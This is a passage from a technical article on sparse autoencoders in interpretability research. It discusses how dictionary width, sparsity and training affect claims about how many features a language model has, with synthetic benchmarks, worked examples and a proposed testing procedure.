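The two SAEs had the same width and hyperparameters and saw the data in the same order, so the nested loss probably caused the difference. Composites were also less common in the SAE with the nested loss. In a separate comparison with 36,864 latents, a meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK directions and 42% in the Matryoshka directions.

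These gains came with somewhat worse reconstruction and, with five nested dictionaries, about 50% more training time. When Bussmann and colleagues gave the small dictionaries less weight in the loss, Gemma's predictions from the reconstructed activations improved, but absorption got worse. On models trained to play board games, where the researchers could check latents against known features of the board, the Matryoshka SAEs had no clear advantage.

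The results weaken the case against a canonical list, because much of the splitting and absorption in wide dictionaries is avoidable. But they don't produce such a list. The researchers choose the nested widths, and that choice influences which latents have to stay general. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also cautions that the nested loss doesn't guarantee the same latents across training runs or sparsity levels, so the resulting list may not be unique.

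### A criterion for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, work out conditions under which a privileged list would have to exist. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most *K* features from a list of *M*, and that the directions are distinct enough to recover the strengths of the active features. They also assume that every combination of *K* features occurs, with strengths that vary freely. Under these conditions, they prove the following about any other dictionary that describes all the activations exactly and also has sufficiently distinct directions:

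- It can't make do with fewer than *K* active latents on every input.
- If it has fewer than *M* latents, some inputs need at least 2*K* active ones.
- If it has the same *M* and *K*, it is the same list in a different order.

Atomic features are therefore the ones used in the most concise exact description. Adding a "red triangle" latent doesn't improve that description, because it covers only one ratio of red to triangle.

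Dogs and labradors break the assumption that features combine freely, since a labrador is always a dog. For families like this, with one general feature and two specific ones, Peng and colleagues prove a weaker result, which concerns when latents fire instead of where they point. The directions themselves are no longer unique, because for any λ of zero or more,

$$z_p\,\mathbf{p} + z_a\,\mathbf{a} = (z_p + \lambda z_a)\,\mathbf{p} + z_a\,(\mathbf{a} - \lambda\mathbf{p})$$

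Both sides use two active latents that fire on the same inputs, but the "labrador" direction is different.

Nobody can list all *M* features of a real model to check the criterion directly. Peng and colleagues therefore derive what a dictionary with only *m* latents should find. If $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which feature *i* is active, a well-trained dictionary recovers the feature whenever

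$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where the features are in order of frequency and *C* is a constant. A feature must be common enough compared with all the features beyond the dictionary's width put together. The guarantee is weak. If frequency falls with the square of rank, a dictionary 32 times as wide is guaranteed only about 5.7 times as many features, although the researchers' simulations recovered many more than the guarantee.

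If the theory is right, wider dictionaries should keep the common latents of narrower ones, dictionaries trained on different data should share latents, and wide enough dictionaries should have both general and specific latents. The researchers tested this with TopK SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector:

- About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match above 0.7 in every wider dictionary.
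- Dictionaries with 16,384 latents shared 26 to 59% of their directions when trained on different data. For principal components, the share was never above 15%.
- On known hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species, latents at every level matched the categories best at a width of about 65,000 or 131,000.

The 70% figure is compatible with the stitching results. Peng and colleagues measure how many latents from narrow dictionaries survive in wider ones, while Leask and colleagues measure how many latents in wide dictionaries have a counterpart in a narrow one. A wider dictionary could keep every latent from a narrower one and still consist mostly of new latents. About 2,900 directions survive, or 2% of the widest dictionary, and the test can't show how many of that dictionary's other directions would survive a further increase in width.

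The most surprising result is that a general latent disappeared and then came back. For each text beginning, the table gives the share of texts on which the best latent for "starts with a" fired.

| Width | Active latents | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

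At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of those cases. At 131,072, the dictionary had both the specific latents and a nearly complete general one, but the number of active latents had also risen from 32 to 128. When Peng and colleagues gave the narrower dictionaries as many active latents as the widest, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. If so, the composites in the GPT-2 dictionaries could be due more to their L0 of about 40 than to their width.

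This explanation is hard to reconcile with the seed experiments on GPT-2, where allowing more active latents made the dictionaries agree less. If 32 active latents were too few and allowing more brought an SAE closer to a unique list, one would expect agreement to rise. The two sets of experiments used different kinds of activations, and Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream of language models as a natural next test. Their theory also requires the right number of active latents, *K*, which is as unknown for a real model as the right width.

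## Synthetic data in which the number of features is known

Nobody knows how many features a trained language model has, so researchers cannot check a count against the true number. Shi and colleagues point out that researchers therefore judge recovered features indirectly, for instance by how well a written description of a latent predicts when it fires. Synthetic data allows a direct check. Researchers choose a list of feature directions, decide how often each feature occurs, and add up the active ones to make artificial activations. They train an SAE on the sums alone and compare its latents with the list.

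### Reading the number from agreement between dictionaries

In 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, working at the AI safety company Conjecture, tried to use such data to work out the number of features in a real model. For their interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, they generated toy activations in 256 dimensions from 512 features, with about five active at a time. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together.

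Their main measure compares two dictionaries of different widths. For each of the *M* directions in the narrower one, it finds the most similar direction in the wider one and averages the results:

$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max_{j}\,\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}'_j)$$

The name stands for mean max cosine similarity. If the narrower dictionary has exactly the right width, it should learn the true features. The wider one should learn them too, along with some surplus latents that don't affect the score, so the score should be close to 1. If the narrower dictionary is too narrow, it may learn blends of features that the wider one doesn't contain. If it is too wide, it has surplus latents with no good counterpart in the wider one. Agreement should therefore peak when the narrower dictionary's width matches the true number of features, as it did on the toy data.

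The argument is weak in the case of the narrow dictionary. According to the report, this dictionary might learn only the most common features instead of blends. All of these features would reappear in a wider dictionary, so agreement between the two would be high even though many features were missing.

Dead latents were a second clue to the right dictionary size. On the toy data, they almost never appeared when the dictionary had 512 latents or fewer, and they became common when the dictionary was too wide or the L1 penalty was too strong. The widest dictionary without dead latents might therefore be the right size.

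Neither method gave a clear feature count for a real model, a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters. Dictionaries of different widths often had quite different latents, and their agreement did not clearly peak at any width. Even the widest dictionaries had no dead latents. The Conjecture team took these results as very weak evidence that the model has more than 100,000 features, or about 400 for each of the 256 dimensions in its residual stream.

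One of the researchers later regretted publishing that figure because many readers had given it too much weight. The researcher also called it a mistake to divide the L1 penalty by the number of latents, which weakens the penalty as the dictionary grows. The weaker penalty may partly explain why the widest dictionaries had no dead latents.

In early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge repeated the experiment on a much smaller model, whose residual stream had only 16 dimensions. They also made the toy data harder, with eight features per dimension instead of two (*Minor sparse coding update*). The plots for the toy data and the model now looked much more alike, and they suspected that they had badly undertrained the earlier SAEs. When they announced these results, they very tentatively put the number of features in one MLP layer at 512 to 1,024, and estimated that about 600 would be easy to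 label.

Sharkey and colleagues marked six of 31 randomly sampled latents as responding, or possibly responding, to several unrelated things. One fired on the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", and another on both the word "parking" and the token "Im".

### A benchmark with 16,384 features

A larger test came from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*. Their standard data set has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and an average of 34 are active at once. The generator makes each activation in four steps:

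1. It draws correlated random numbers and switches on the features whose numbers exceed their thresholds. The thresholds give the most common feature a firing probability of 0.4 and the rarest about 0.0005.
2. It gives each active feature a random strength, usually around 4 or 5.
3. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features. A child can fire only with its parent, two children of the same parent can't fire together, and a child is stronger when its parent is stronger.
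4. It multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, along with a small constant vector.

The benchmark scores a dictionary by pairing its latents one to one with true features, using the same Hungarian algorithm as Ghosh and colleagues. The score, called the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), is the average absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. A score of 1 means every pair matches exactly, while random directions would score roughly 0.15. A dictionary with 4,096 latents is scored on only 4,096 pairs, so it could score 1 and still lack three quarters of the features.

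Two other scores, precision and recall, measure how well each latent detects the true feature closest to its direction. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which that feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. The F1 score combines the two. The evaluation set is also used to count dead latents.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing SAEs with 4,096 latents because they assume that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features. At this width, Matryoshka SAEs detected features best, with an F1 of about 0.88, while BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs performed nearly equally. Logistic regression probes trained with the correct answers averaged an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained enough information to detect these features better than any SAE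 did.

Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed the activations best. However, their latents matched the true features less well than those of BatchTopK, JumpReLU or Matryoshka SAEs. When the researchers put the same features into fewer dimensions, so that the directions overlapped more, Matching Pursuit reconstructed the activations better but recovered the features less well. An SAE's reconstruction can therefore improve at a fixed width without its latents matching the true features any better.

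### Alive latents and recovered features

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* ran the same benchmark with 4,096 latents and with 16,384, the true number of features. Its own method, BeFOND, has no encoder and takes many small steps to work out which latents are active. The table gives averages over three seeds. Here F1 is an average over true features instead of latents, and the rarest quarter is the 25% of features that occur least often.

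| Method | MCC at 4,096 | Dead at 4,096 | MCC at 16,384 | Dead at 16,384 | F1 at 16,384 | F1, rarest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.602 | 0 | 0.651 | 149 | 0.641 | 0.524 |
| BatchTopK | 0.725 | 45 | 0.536 | 1,672 | 0.445 | 0.298 |
| JumpReLU | 0.745 | 1 | 0.483 | 8,092 | 0.326 | 0.187 |
| Matryoshka | 0.756 | 51 | 0.583 | 5,159 | 0.546 | 0.405 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.708 | 0 | 0.813 | 2 | 0.783 | 0.824 |
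| BeFOND | 0.812 | 0 | 0.898 | fewer than 1 | 0.970 | 0.952 |

In the JumpReLU SAEs with 16,384 latents, about half the latents were dead even though the data had exactly one true feature per latent. Someone applying the dead-latent rule from 2022 would have wrongly concluded that these dictionaries were too wide.

The L1 SAE shows the opposite problem. It had 149 dead latents and 16,235 alive ones, so counting the alive latents would give the true number of features to within 1%. But the SAE recovered many of the features poorly. Its average match was only 0.651, and its F1 for the rarest quarter of features was 0.524.

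At a fixed width, having more alive latents doesn't guarantee better recovery. If the dead latents matched true features no better than random directions, the 8,292 alive latents in the JumpReLU SAE would have an average match of about 0.81, compared with about 0.58 for the 14,712 in the BatchTopK SAE. This rough calculation suggests that the alive latents matched true features more closely in the SAE that had far fewer of them.

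The number of alive latents also varied with the number of features held fixed. With 4,096 latents and the same 16,384 features, the JumpReLU SAEs had no dead latents in 1,536 dimensions but about 1,235 dead latents in 256 dimensions.

Part of the poor recovery at 16,384 latents came from the training recipe. The paper tested versions with additional measures against dead latents, a learning rate that fell near the end of training, and retuned sparsity. For JumpReLU, the number of dead latents dropped to 367, MCC rose to 0.861, and F1 for the rarest quarter rose to 0.729. BatchTopK improved to an MCC of 0.812, but its F1 for the rarest quarter was still only 0.585. Each result comes from one seed, and because several things changed at once, the results don't show which change helped most.

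### Why rare features take longer

The same paper gives a reason for the difficulty with rare features. When a feature occurs on a share ρ of inputs, its latent's average decoder gradient is proportional to ρ. In the simplest case, with a single isolated feature and ordinary gradient descent at learning rate η, the share of the initial decoder error left after training time *t* is

$$e^{-\eta\rho t}$$

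A feature with a frequency of 0.0005 would therefore take 800 times as long to learn as one with a frequency of 0.4. Most SAEs are trained with Adam, an optimiser that reduces this gap by rescaling each weight's updates. Under the paper's simplified analysis of Adam, the slowest direction would still take at least √800 (about 28) times as long as the fastest.

BeFOND divides out the frequency by using a natural gradient, which measures the size of an update by its effect on the model's probability distribution. In the idealised case, rare and common features then converge at the same rate. BeFOND's high score for the rarest quarter of features fits this explanation, but it also differs from the SAEs in how it infers which latents are active.

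### A wrong L0 at the right width

Even at the right width, the latents may not match the features. In an earlier paper, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argued that an incorrect L0 leads to incorrect features.

Let **a** and **b** be two features at right angles, each with strength 1, and give the dictionary two latents. Suppose **a** occurs alone on 60 tokens, **b** occurs alone on some others, and both occur together on 20. If only one latent may fire per token, it has to do its best alone on those 20. When the latent for **a** handles them and its direction tilts towards **b** by an angle θ, its total squared error is

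$$60\sin^2\theta + 20\,(1-\sin 2\theta)$$

At θ = 0, where the latent matches **a** exactly, the error is 20. The error is lowest, about 13.9, at an angle of about 17 degrees. A latent that mixes some of **b** into **a** therefore gives a lower loss than one that matches **a** exactly, even though there are as many latents as features. The mixed latent would still pass the usual cut-off of 0.7, because its cosine similarity to **a** is 0.96.

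An L0 that is too high causes a different problem. Suppose **a** and **b** never occur together, but two latents may fire on every token without penalty. Latents that point exactly along **a** and **b** reconstruct everything perfectly. So does a pair in which each latent points 10 degrees outside its feature, because both features lie between the two directions. The loss is zero in both cases, so training does not favor the true features.

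The 2022 results on toy data are consistent with this reasoning. With a dictionary of exactly 512 latents, the SAE recovered the features only when the L1 penalty weight was roughly between 0.03 and 0.3. With a weaker penalty, it could reconstruct the activations well and still miss the true features. Wider dictionaries needed a stronger penalty, but with a suitable one the Conjecture team could recover almost all 512 features from dictionaries up to eight times as wide as necessary. However, the widest of these has 4,096 latents, so at least 3,584 of them identify no additional features, and the team's measure of recovery ignored them.

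In SynthSAEBench, a higher L0 increased recall but reduced precision, and no L0 from 15 to 45 gave nearly perfect detection. For SAEs with 4,096 latents, an L0 of 25 seemed to work well for most designs, although the data has 34 active features on average. This makes sense because many of the active features have no latent of their own in a dictionary that narrow. So even if researchers knew how many features were active in a language model, they couldn't use that number as the L0 for a dictionary with fewer latents than there are features.

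### From synthetic data to real models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound on difficulty. Every feature in it is a single direction, as SAEs assume, so a method that fails on it is unlikely to work on a language model. They conclude that the bottleneck is in the SAEs and their training, not in the linear representation hypothesis. That conclusion holds for the synthetic data, where the hypothesis is true by design. In a language model, the SAEs and their training could be inadequate and the hypothesis could also be partly wrong.

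The benchmark is also harder than a large model in one respect, because its features overlap more than trillions of random directions would in the thousands of dimensions of a modern language model. The overlap doesn't seem to be the main reason for the failures at 4,096 latents, since doubling the number of dimensions to 1,536 didn't help. JumpReLU's MCC stayed at about 0.74, and BatchTopK's fell to 0.64.

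Success on the benchmark is harder to generalize to language models, especially for rare features. The benchmark's rarest features occur about once in 2,000 samples, so a training run of 200 million samples contains roughly 100,000 examples of each. A feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens would appear only about 1,600 times in the 16 billion tokens used to train the widest Gemma Scope SAEs. The benchmark also has no curved features, so it doesn't test how many latents an SAE would use to represent them.

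BeFOND's advantage was much smaller on Gemma 2 2B. In a BeFOND SAE with 524,288 latents, the best single latent classified texts correctly 78.9% of the time on average across 113 tasks, compared with 77.4% for a Matryoshka SAE trained on the same number of tokens. On a test of changing one attribute of a concept without affecting others, BeFOND scored 0.827 and BatchTopK 0.748. These results suggest that BeFOND's latents are more useful, but their number can't be checked because there is no list of Gemma's true features.

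Researchers could try to adjust the synthetic data until it resembled a real layer, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know how to set the number of features, their correlations or their hierarchy. Overlap between features would be a poor guide to the number. For *N* random directions in *D* dimensions, they estimate the average similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour as

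$$\rho_{\text{mm}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{D}}$$

By this formula, going from 16,384 features to 1.6 million in the same 768 dimensions would increase the overlap by only about a fifth.

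## Which claims about a model's features survive a larger dictionary

Researchers can make many claims about a model's features without the complete list that synthetic data provides. For example, they may only want to say that a model distinguishes texts about bribery, or that a dictionary covers most London boroughs. Some kinds of claims hold up better than others when someone trains a wider dictionary or trains the same one for longer.

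| Claim | What a larger or better-trained dictionary does to it | What the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| A concept has a latent | The latent may split or develop gaps, but the original finding stands | Tests on labelled texts and an intervention on the model |
| A concept has no latent | Often overturns it | A known success rate for finding similar concepts |
| The model has *N* features | Usually changes *N* | A definition of one feature and a way to find them all |
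| The model has at least *N* features | May reveal that several of the *N* are parts of one feature | Evidence that *N* latents stand for *N* distinct features |
| A given share of the features are of some kind | Can move the share either way | The same result at several widths under one rule |
| The dictionary covers a given share of a named list | Usually raises coverage, though absorption can lower it | A list and a pass mark chosen in advance |
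| One model has more features than another | Can reverse the order | Comparable SAEs for both models at several widths |

### Finding a latent

Claims that a feature exists hold up best when the dictionary grows. Suppose a researcher finds a latent that fires on texts about bribery. A wider dictionary might have five bribery latents, or one that fires only when someone bribes a judge. The first latent's direction would still exist, and removing it from the activations would still have the effect the researcher measured.

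However, the claim is only that a direction in one layer responds to bribery. Bribery may not be one of the model's basic features, since the direction could be a composite of crime, money and public office.

A list of texts on which the latent fires strongly is not enough to support even the limited claim. One necessary check is whether the latent also fires on bribery texts that someone else chose. In their tests of atomic features, Peng and colleagues picked the best latent and firing threshold for each category on one set of labelled texts, then calculated the F1 score on another. The second set is needed because the best of 131,072 latents may fit a small set of texts by luck.

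Another check is whether the latent affects the model. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, selected latents that should promote a coherent group of tokens, such as variants of "trust". They switched off each latent on the text where it fires most strongly and measured the change in the model's score for the token that the latent should promote most. For comparison, they switched off another latent that fired at the same position and had a decoder direction of nearly the same length, but had no coherent token group. The selected latent had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, which rules out that removing any direction of that size would do the same. But the tests can't reveal texts that a latent misses, because they used only text where it fires most strongly.

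A latent can be meaningful even if switching it off has little effect. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied latents that respond to one word and its variants. In 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer and one type of SAE, switching off these latents lowered the model's score for the word more than switching off comparable latents did. In SAEs for two Llama-based models, however, the word's rank among the predictions usually changed little, which suggests that other latents carried the same information. In a dictionary with many split latents, switching them off one at a time could make each look unimportant even if the model depends on the information they share.

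The measured effect of a latent also depends on the type of SAE. Cho and colleagues compared latents for the same word from different SAEs in two Gemma models, and found that BatchTopK latents had larger effects on later layers than Gemma Scope latents. Researchers should therefore name the SAE when they describe how much a model relies on a latent.

### Finding no latent

A search can miss a feature that the model has. The cause may be the dictionary's width, training or seed, or it may be feature absorption. The researcher may also have inspected only a few latents and missed the relevant one.

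Bayes' rule gives a rough measure of how much a failed search should count. Let *c* be the chance that the search finds a latent if the model has the feature, and suppose that it never reports one otherwise. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{absent}\mid\text{none found})}{P(\text{present}\mid\text{none found})} = \frac{1}{1-c}\cdot\frac{P(\text{absent})}{P(\text{present})}$$

How much a failed search reveals depends on *c*, the chance that the dictionary has a latent for a feature the model represents. If *c* is 0.6, about the share of London boroughs that had a latent in the widest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, a failed search multiplies the odds that the feature is absent by 2.5. If *c* is 0.05, it multiplies them by only 1.05. Researchers would have to estimate *c* from concepts that they know the model represents and that are about as common and abstract as the one they are looking for. The borough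 figure would be far too high for a rare concept.

If a researcher already knows which concept to look for, a linear probe is usually the better tool. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, discuss an evaluation with 113 classification tasks, in which classifiers that used SAE latents did no better than classifiers that used the model's activations directly. They explain that the SAE's only input is the activation, so it can lose information about the token but can't add any. If a probe detects bribery but the dictionary has no latent for it, the dictionary is incomplete. The probe's success doesn't prove that the model uses the information, which again requires an intervention.

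### Why an alive count is not a bound

We can't infer from the number of alive latents that a model has at least that many features, or that it has roughly that many in total.

Let *F* be the number of features in the layer, under whatever definition the researcher has chosen, and *A* the number of alive latents. Let *U* be the number of features without a latent of their own. Let *E* be the number of extra latents, beyond one for each feature that has its own. Then

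$$F = A - E + U$$

The alive count is an upper bound on the number of features only if the number of missing features, *U*, is no larger than the number of extra latents, *E*. It is a lower bound only if *E* is no larger than *U*. Researchers know neither number for a language model. Suppose a dictionary has 62,000 alive latents. If 40,000 of them are extra and 5,000 features are missing, the model has 27,000 features. If 10,000 are extra and a million features are missing, it has 1,052,000.

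The stitching experiments on GPT-2 suggest that dictionaries of every width may miss features. Extra latents are just as plausible, since splits, composites and subdivided curved features all add to *E*. Widening a dictionary may therefore reduce the number of missing features, *U*, and increase the number of extra latents, *E*.

#### What a lower bound would take

To claim at least *N* features, a researcher would need *N* latents that meet these conditions:

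- **One definition of a feature.** The researcher decides beforehand whether, for example, the circle of weekdays counts as one feature or seven.
- **A link to the model.** Switching the latent off changes the model's behaviour in the expected way, and an SAE trained on a model with random weights doesn't produce similar latents.
- **No shared feature.** No two of the latents are pieces of the same feature. Decoder directions alone can't settle this, so the researcher also compares when the latents fire and what they do to the model's predictions.
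- **No mere combinations.** If a latent responds to blue squares, the model treats blue squares differently from what its separate responses to "blue" and "square" would predict.

Checking all the latents would take too long, but a random sample is enough for an estimate. For each sampled latent that passes, the researcher searches the whole dictionary for others that represent the same feature. If the group has *g* latents, each counts as 1/*g* of a feature. With a sample of *n* latents, the estimate is

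$$\frac{A}{n}\sum_{\text{passing } i}\frac{1}{g_i}$$

Suppose 80 of 200 sampled latents pass. Forty are alone and count as 1 each, and forty belong to groups of four and count as 1/4 each, so the sum is 40 + 10 = 50. With 62,000 alive latents, the estimate is 50/200 of that number, or 15,500 features. Allowing for sampling error, the researcher could claim at least about 12,700 features with 95% confidence, which is about a fifth of the alive count. Finding the group members is the difficult part, because missing some of them would make the estimate too high.

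In their theory of atomic features, Peng and colleagues prove that wider dictionaries share at least the directions of the most common features. The dictionaries may share other directions too, so the number of latents that recur at every width can exceed the number of features that the theorem guarantees. The roughly 2,900 directions that recurred in their experiments, for example, could include common composites that every dictionary learns.

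Peng and colleagues' matching rule is also loose. A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so two latents in different wide dictionaries could both match the same narrow latent and still be at right angles to each other. For one of the two embedding models, 72.6% of the latents at a width of 4,096 recurred when they compared directions, but only 59.7% did when they compared firing patterns.

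### Shares of a changing total

Dictionary width affects both the number of latents of a given kind and the total. The percentage of that kind is a safer figure than the count only if the added latents contain the same mixture as the old ones.

Counts of single-word features in GPT-2 small do not survive a larger dictionary. Cho and colleagues counted the latents that respond to a single word in dictionaries of different widths. Such latents made up 0.8% of a dictionary with 3,072 latents (four times the activation's 768 dimensions) and 1.48% of one with 24,576 latents (32 times the dimensions), or about 25 and 364 latents. Their number grew about fifteenfold while the width grew eightfold, although GPT-2 had not changed.

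Cho and colleagues also calculate the 1.48% in an unusual way. They count 364 latents across all twelve layers, 331 of them in the first, but divide by the width of a single layer's dictionary. The share is 0.12% of the latents in all twelve layers, or 1.35% in the first layer alone. The fifteenfold growth holds only if they calculated the share the same way at both widths.

The definition matters even more than the width. Cho and colleagues looked at the 20 tokens on which a latent fired most strongly. They required the second-highest activation to be at least 30% below the highest, and at least 60% of the tokens to be the same word. They also excluded fragments of words. Other cut-offs give very different results for the same 24,576-latent dictionaries:

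| Minimum gap between top two | Minimum share of the same word | Word fragments | Latents | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | included | 7,171 | 29.2% |
| 30% | 60% | included | 4,227 | 17.2% |
| 30% | 60% | excluded | 364 | 1.48% |
| 40% | 70% | excluded | 148 | 0.60% |

A share can also look stable because of how researchers measure it. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the share of single-word latents was 0.96% with about 16,000 latents and 1.00% with about 65,000. Cho and colleagues used a different rule here, which compares each decoder direction with the model's own vectors for single tokens. It selects a latent only if its best token stands out more than the best tokens of 99% of the layer's latents do, so the share can't be much above 1% at any width. The count rose from 158 to 654, but we would expect that under this rule whether or not the mixture of latents had changed.

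### Comparing two models

Differences between models are harder to interpret because the SAEs usually differ as well. Liu and Deng studied how latents take part in attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. Each attention head compares a token's query with other tokens' keys to determine which of those tokens it draws on. Liu and Deng used the model's weights to simulate how one latent, as a query, would divide its attention among all the latents as keys. They call a latent a query specialist if ten keys receive more than 95% of its attention in at least one head.

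| Model | Width | Average share of query specialists | Number per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 16,384 | 39.5% | about 6,500 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16,384 | 53.8% | about 8,800 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32,768 | 9.75% | about 3,200 |

In these figures, Gemma-2-9B's share of specialists is more than five times Llama's. But the Llama dictionary is twice as wide, which could lower its share in several ways.

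The simplest explanation for Llama's smaller share of specialists is that its denominator is twice as large, which would halve the share even if both models had the same number of specialists. This can't explain the whole difference, because Llama also has fewer specialists in absolute terms.

A wider dictionary also spreads each latent's attention over more keys. If ten keys split exactly 95% of a latent's attention equally, and all the other keys split the rest equally, the latent just meets a 95% cut-off. If the dictionary then doubles in width and every new key is weighted like those other keys, the ten keep only about 90%, and the latent no longer qualifies. However, Liu and Deng also report results for a 90% cut-off, and the Llama share is still only 11.7%, so this effect alone explains little.

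Splitting could have a much larger effect. If every key splits into two that receive equal shares, the ten keys that shared the 95% become twenty, and any ten of those receive only 47.5%. With a cut-off of 50%, 21.1% of Llama's latents are specialists, or about 6,900 per layer, which is much closer to Gemma's 8,800. Width could therefore account for most of the difference in numbers if splitting affected mainly the keys, but this calculation shows only that the confound is large enough to matter.

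Liu and Deng suggest that splitting dilutes each latent's score. In their example, a wider dictionary replaces one direction **x** with two shorter copies, α**x** and (1 − α)**x**, and each copy gets only part of the original score. But their method first rescales every direction to a standard size, which removes the factor α. Splitting could still dilute the scores if the new latents pointed in different directions from **x**.

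They present the effects of width as untested hypotheses. One test would be to repeat the measurement on a Gemma layer that has a 32,768-latent SAE in Gemma Scope. If the share dropped towards Llama's, the original difference would be weak evidence of a difference between the models. The two sets of SAEs would still differ in training method.

The rule used to detect features can itself create differences in feature counts. When Cho and colleagues searched by activations, single-word latents were 46 times as common in Gemma-2-9B as in Llama-3.1-8B. They explain that the Llama SAEs were converted from TopK to JumpReLU after training, which changed the activations. A search by decoder direction found 2,872 single-word latents in the same Llama SAEs, all of which fired on the expected word at least once.

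The problem also arises in image models. *Med-SegLens* (Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli, 2026) compared SegFormer and U-Net, two models that outline tumours in brain scans. Tumour-related latents made up 28.8% of active latents for SegFormer and 2.8% for U-Net. Each SAE's width was 16 times the number of dimensions in the activation, so the widths would differ if the chosen layers had different numbers of dimensions.

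Ahmed and colleagues also matched latents between SegFormer models trained on different groups of patients and found that 36 to 59% were shared. To attribute the rest to differences between the groups, one would need the match rate for two runs on the same group, because in language models, runs that differ only in their seed can share fewer than half their latents.

Using the same width for both models removes one confound, but the comparison may still be unfair because a width that suits one model may be too narrow for the other. A stronger claim would require the models to rank in the same order at several widths, and also when the SAEs reconstruct both models' activations equally well.

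### The case for using inventories

Feature inventories can still be useful. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs are most valuable for finding concepts a researcher couldn't have named in advance, and that most disappointing results come from tasks where the concept was already known.

In one example, researchers trained an SAE on vectors that represent news headlines, selected the latents that best predicted how many readers would click, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about surprise attract more clicks. To test it, the researchers can label headlines for surprise directly and compare the click rates. This test doesn't use the latent, so the result doesn't depend on whether the latent missed some surprising headlines or whether another dictionary would split it.

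This use doesn't require the list of latents to be complete or unique. A missing latent means a missed hypothesis, but it doesn't undermine the others. A wider dictionary does produce more false positives, because there are more candidates to test. If none of 10,000 latents had any relation to clicks, about 500 would still pass a test at the 5% level, so the final test should use new headlines.

The headline result is about readers, not the language model. Claims about how a model works need an intervention as their independent check. Peng, Movva and colleagues cite a study in which a model completed a rhyming couplet. Latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the second line, and interventions then confirmed that it was planning the rhyme.

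A stronger defence is that inventories have a stable core, which would make them more than lists of leads. The best evidence comes from the tests of atomic features, where latents recurred across dictionary widths. Peng and colleagues found that frequent latents recurred more often than rare ones. The wider dictionaries also had about as many broad latents as the narrower ones, along with a longer tail of specific ones. By contrast, when the researchers grouped the same texts into more clusters, the clusters became smaller.

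If this holds for language models, researchers could trust a dictionary's frequent latents much more than its rare ones, and a claim about a common concept would usually survive a larger dictionary. But the evidence so far comes from embedding models, and even there, small dictionaries contained misleading latents. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, one fired on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. Peng and colleagues found separate latents for these subjects in a dictionary of 131,072.

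### A test procedure

The following procedure would show how far a claim depends on one particular dictionary:

1. **Write down the claim and the list first.** Before training, choose the concepts to test, the definition of any category and the pass marks. Include concepts that the model demonstrably knows, at several levels of frequency, to estimate how often the search succeeds.
2. **Train at several widths.** Use at least three widths, each perhaps four times the last, with the same layer, text and type of SAE. Two aren't enough, because a general latent can develop gaps at one width and recover at a greater one. Try more than one level of sparsity, since this can also cause splitting.
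3. **Train each width to convergence.** Apply the same stopping rule everywhere, then double the training budget for at least one run per width, using new activations. The latents and the coverage of the list should barely change, not just the loss.
4. **Report alive latents with the sample size.** Count them on samples of, say, 1, 10 and 100 million tokens. If a latent never fires on *n* independent tokens, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 10 million tokens, that is one in 3.3 million.
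5. **Use several seeds.** Train at least three runs at the narrower widths, with different starting weights and a different order of data.
6. **Match latents in both directions.** Report how many narrow latents recur in the wide dictionary and how many wide latents have a counterpart in the narrow one. Compare both with the match rate between seeds at the same width. If 70% recur at a greater width and 75% recur with another seed, the change in width adds little to the disagreement.
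7. **Measure coverage of the list.** For each concept, choose the best latent and threshold on one set of texts and test them on another. Give the score of a linear probe as a comparison, and switch off a sample of the latents to check their effect on the model.

If the number of training tokens needed grows as the width to the power 0.65, as in the GPT-4 experiments, a run at 16 times the width takes about 97 times as much compute. With three widths and three seeds each, the widest runs would use 90% of the total. Training only one seed at the greatest width would cut the total by about 60% but leave no seed comparison at that width.

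A claim that holds across all these runs could still fail at a width nobody has tried. But the procedure would catch the most common errors, and most of its steps are also useful when reporting results from a single SAE.

### An overclaim, rewritten

The following sentence is invented, as are the figures in the corrected version:

> We discovered 620,000 features in the model, 2% of which concern deception, and found that it has no concept of bribery.

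Each part of the sentence turns a result about a dictionary into a fact about the model. A version that reports the measurements would be longer:

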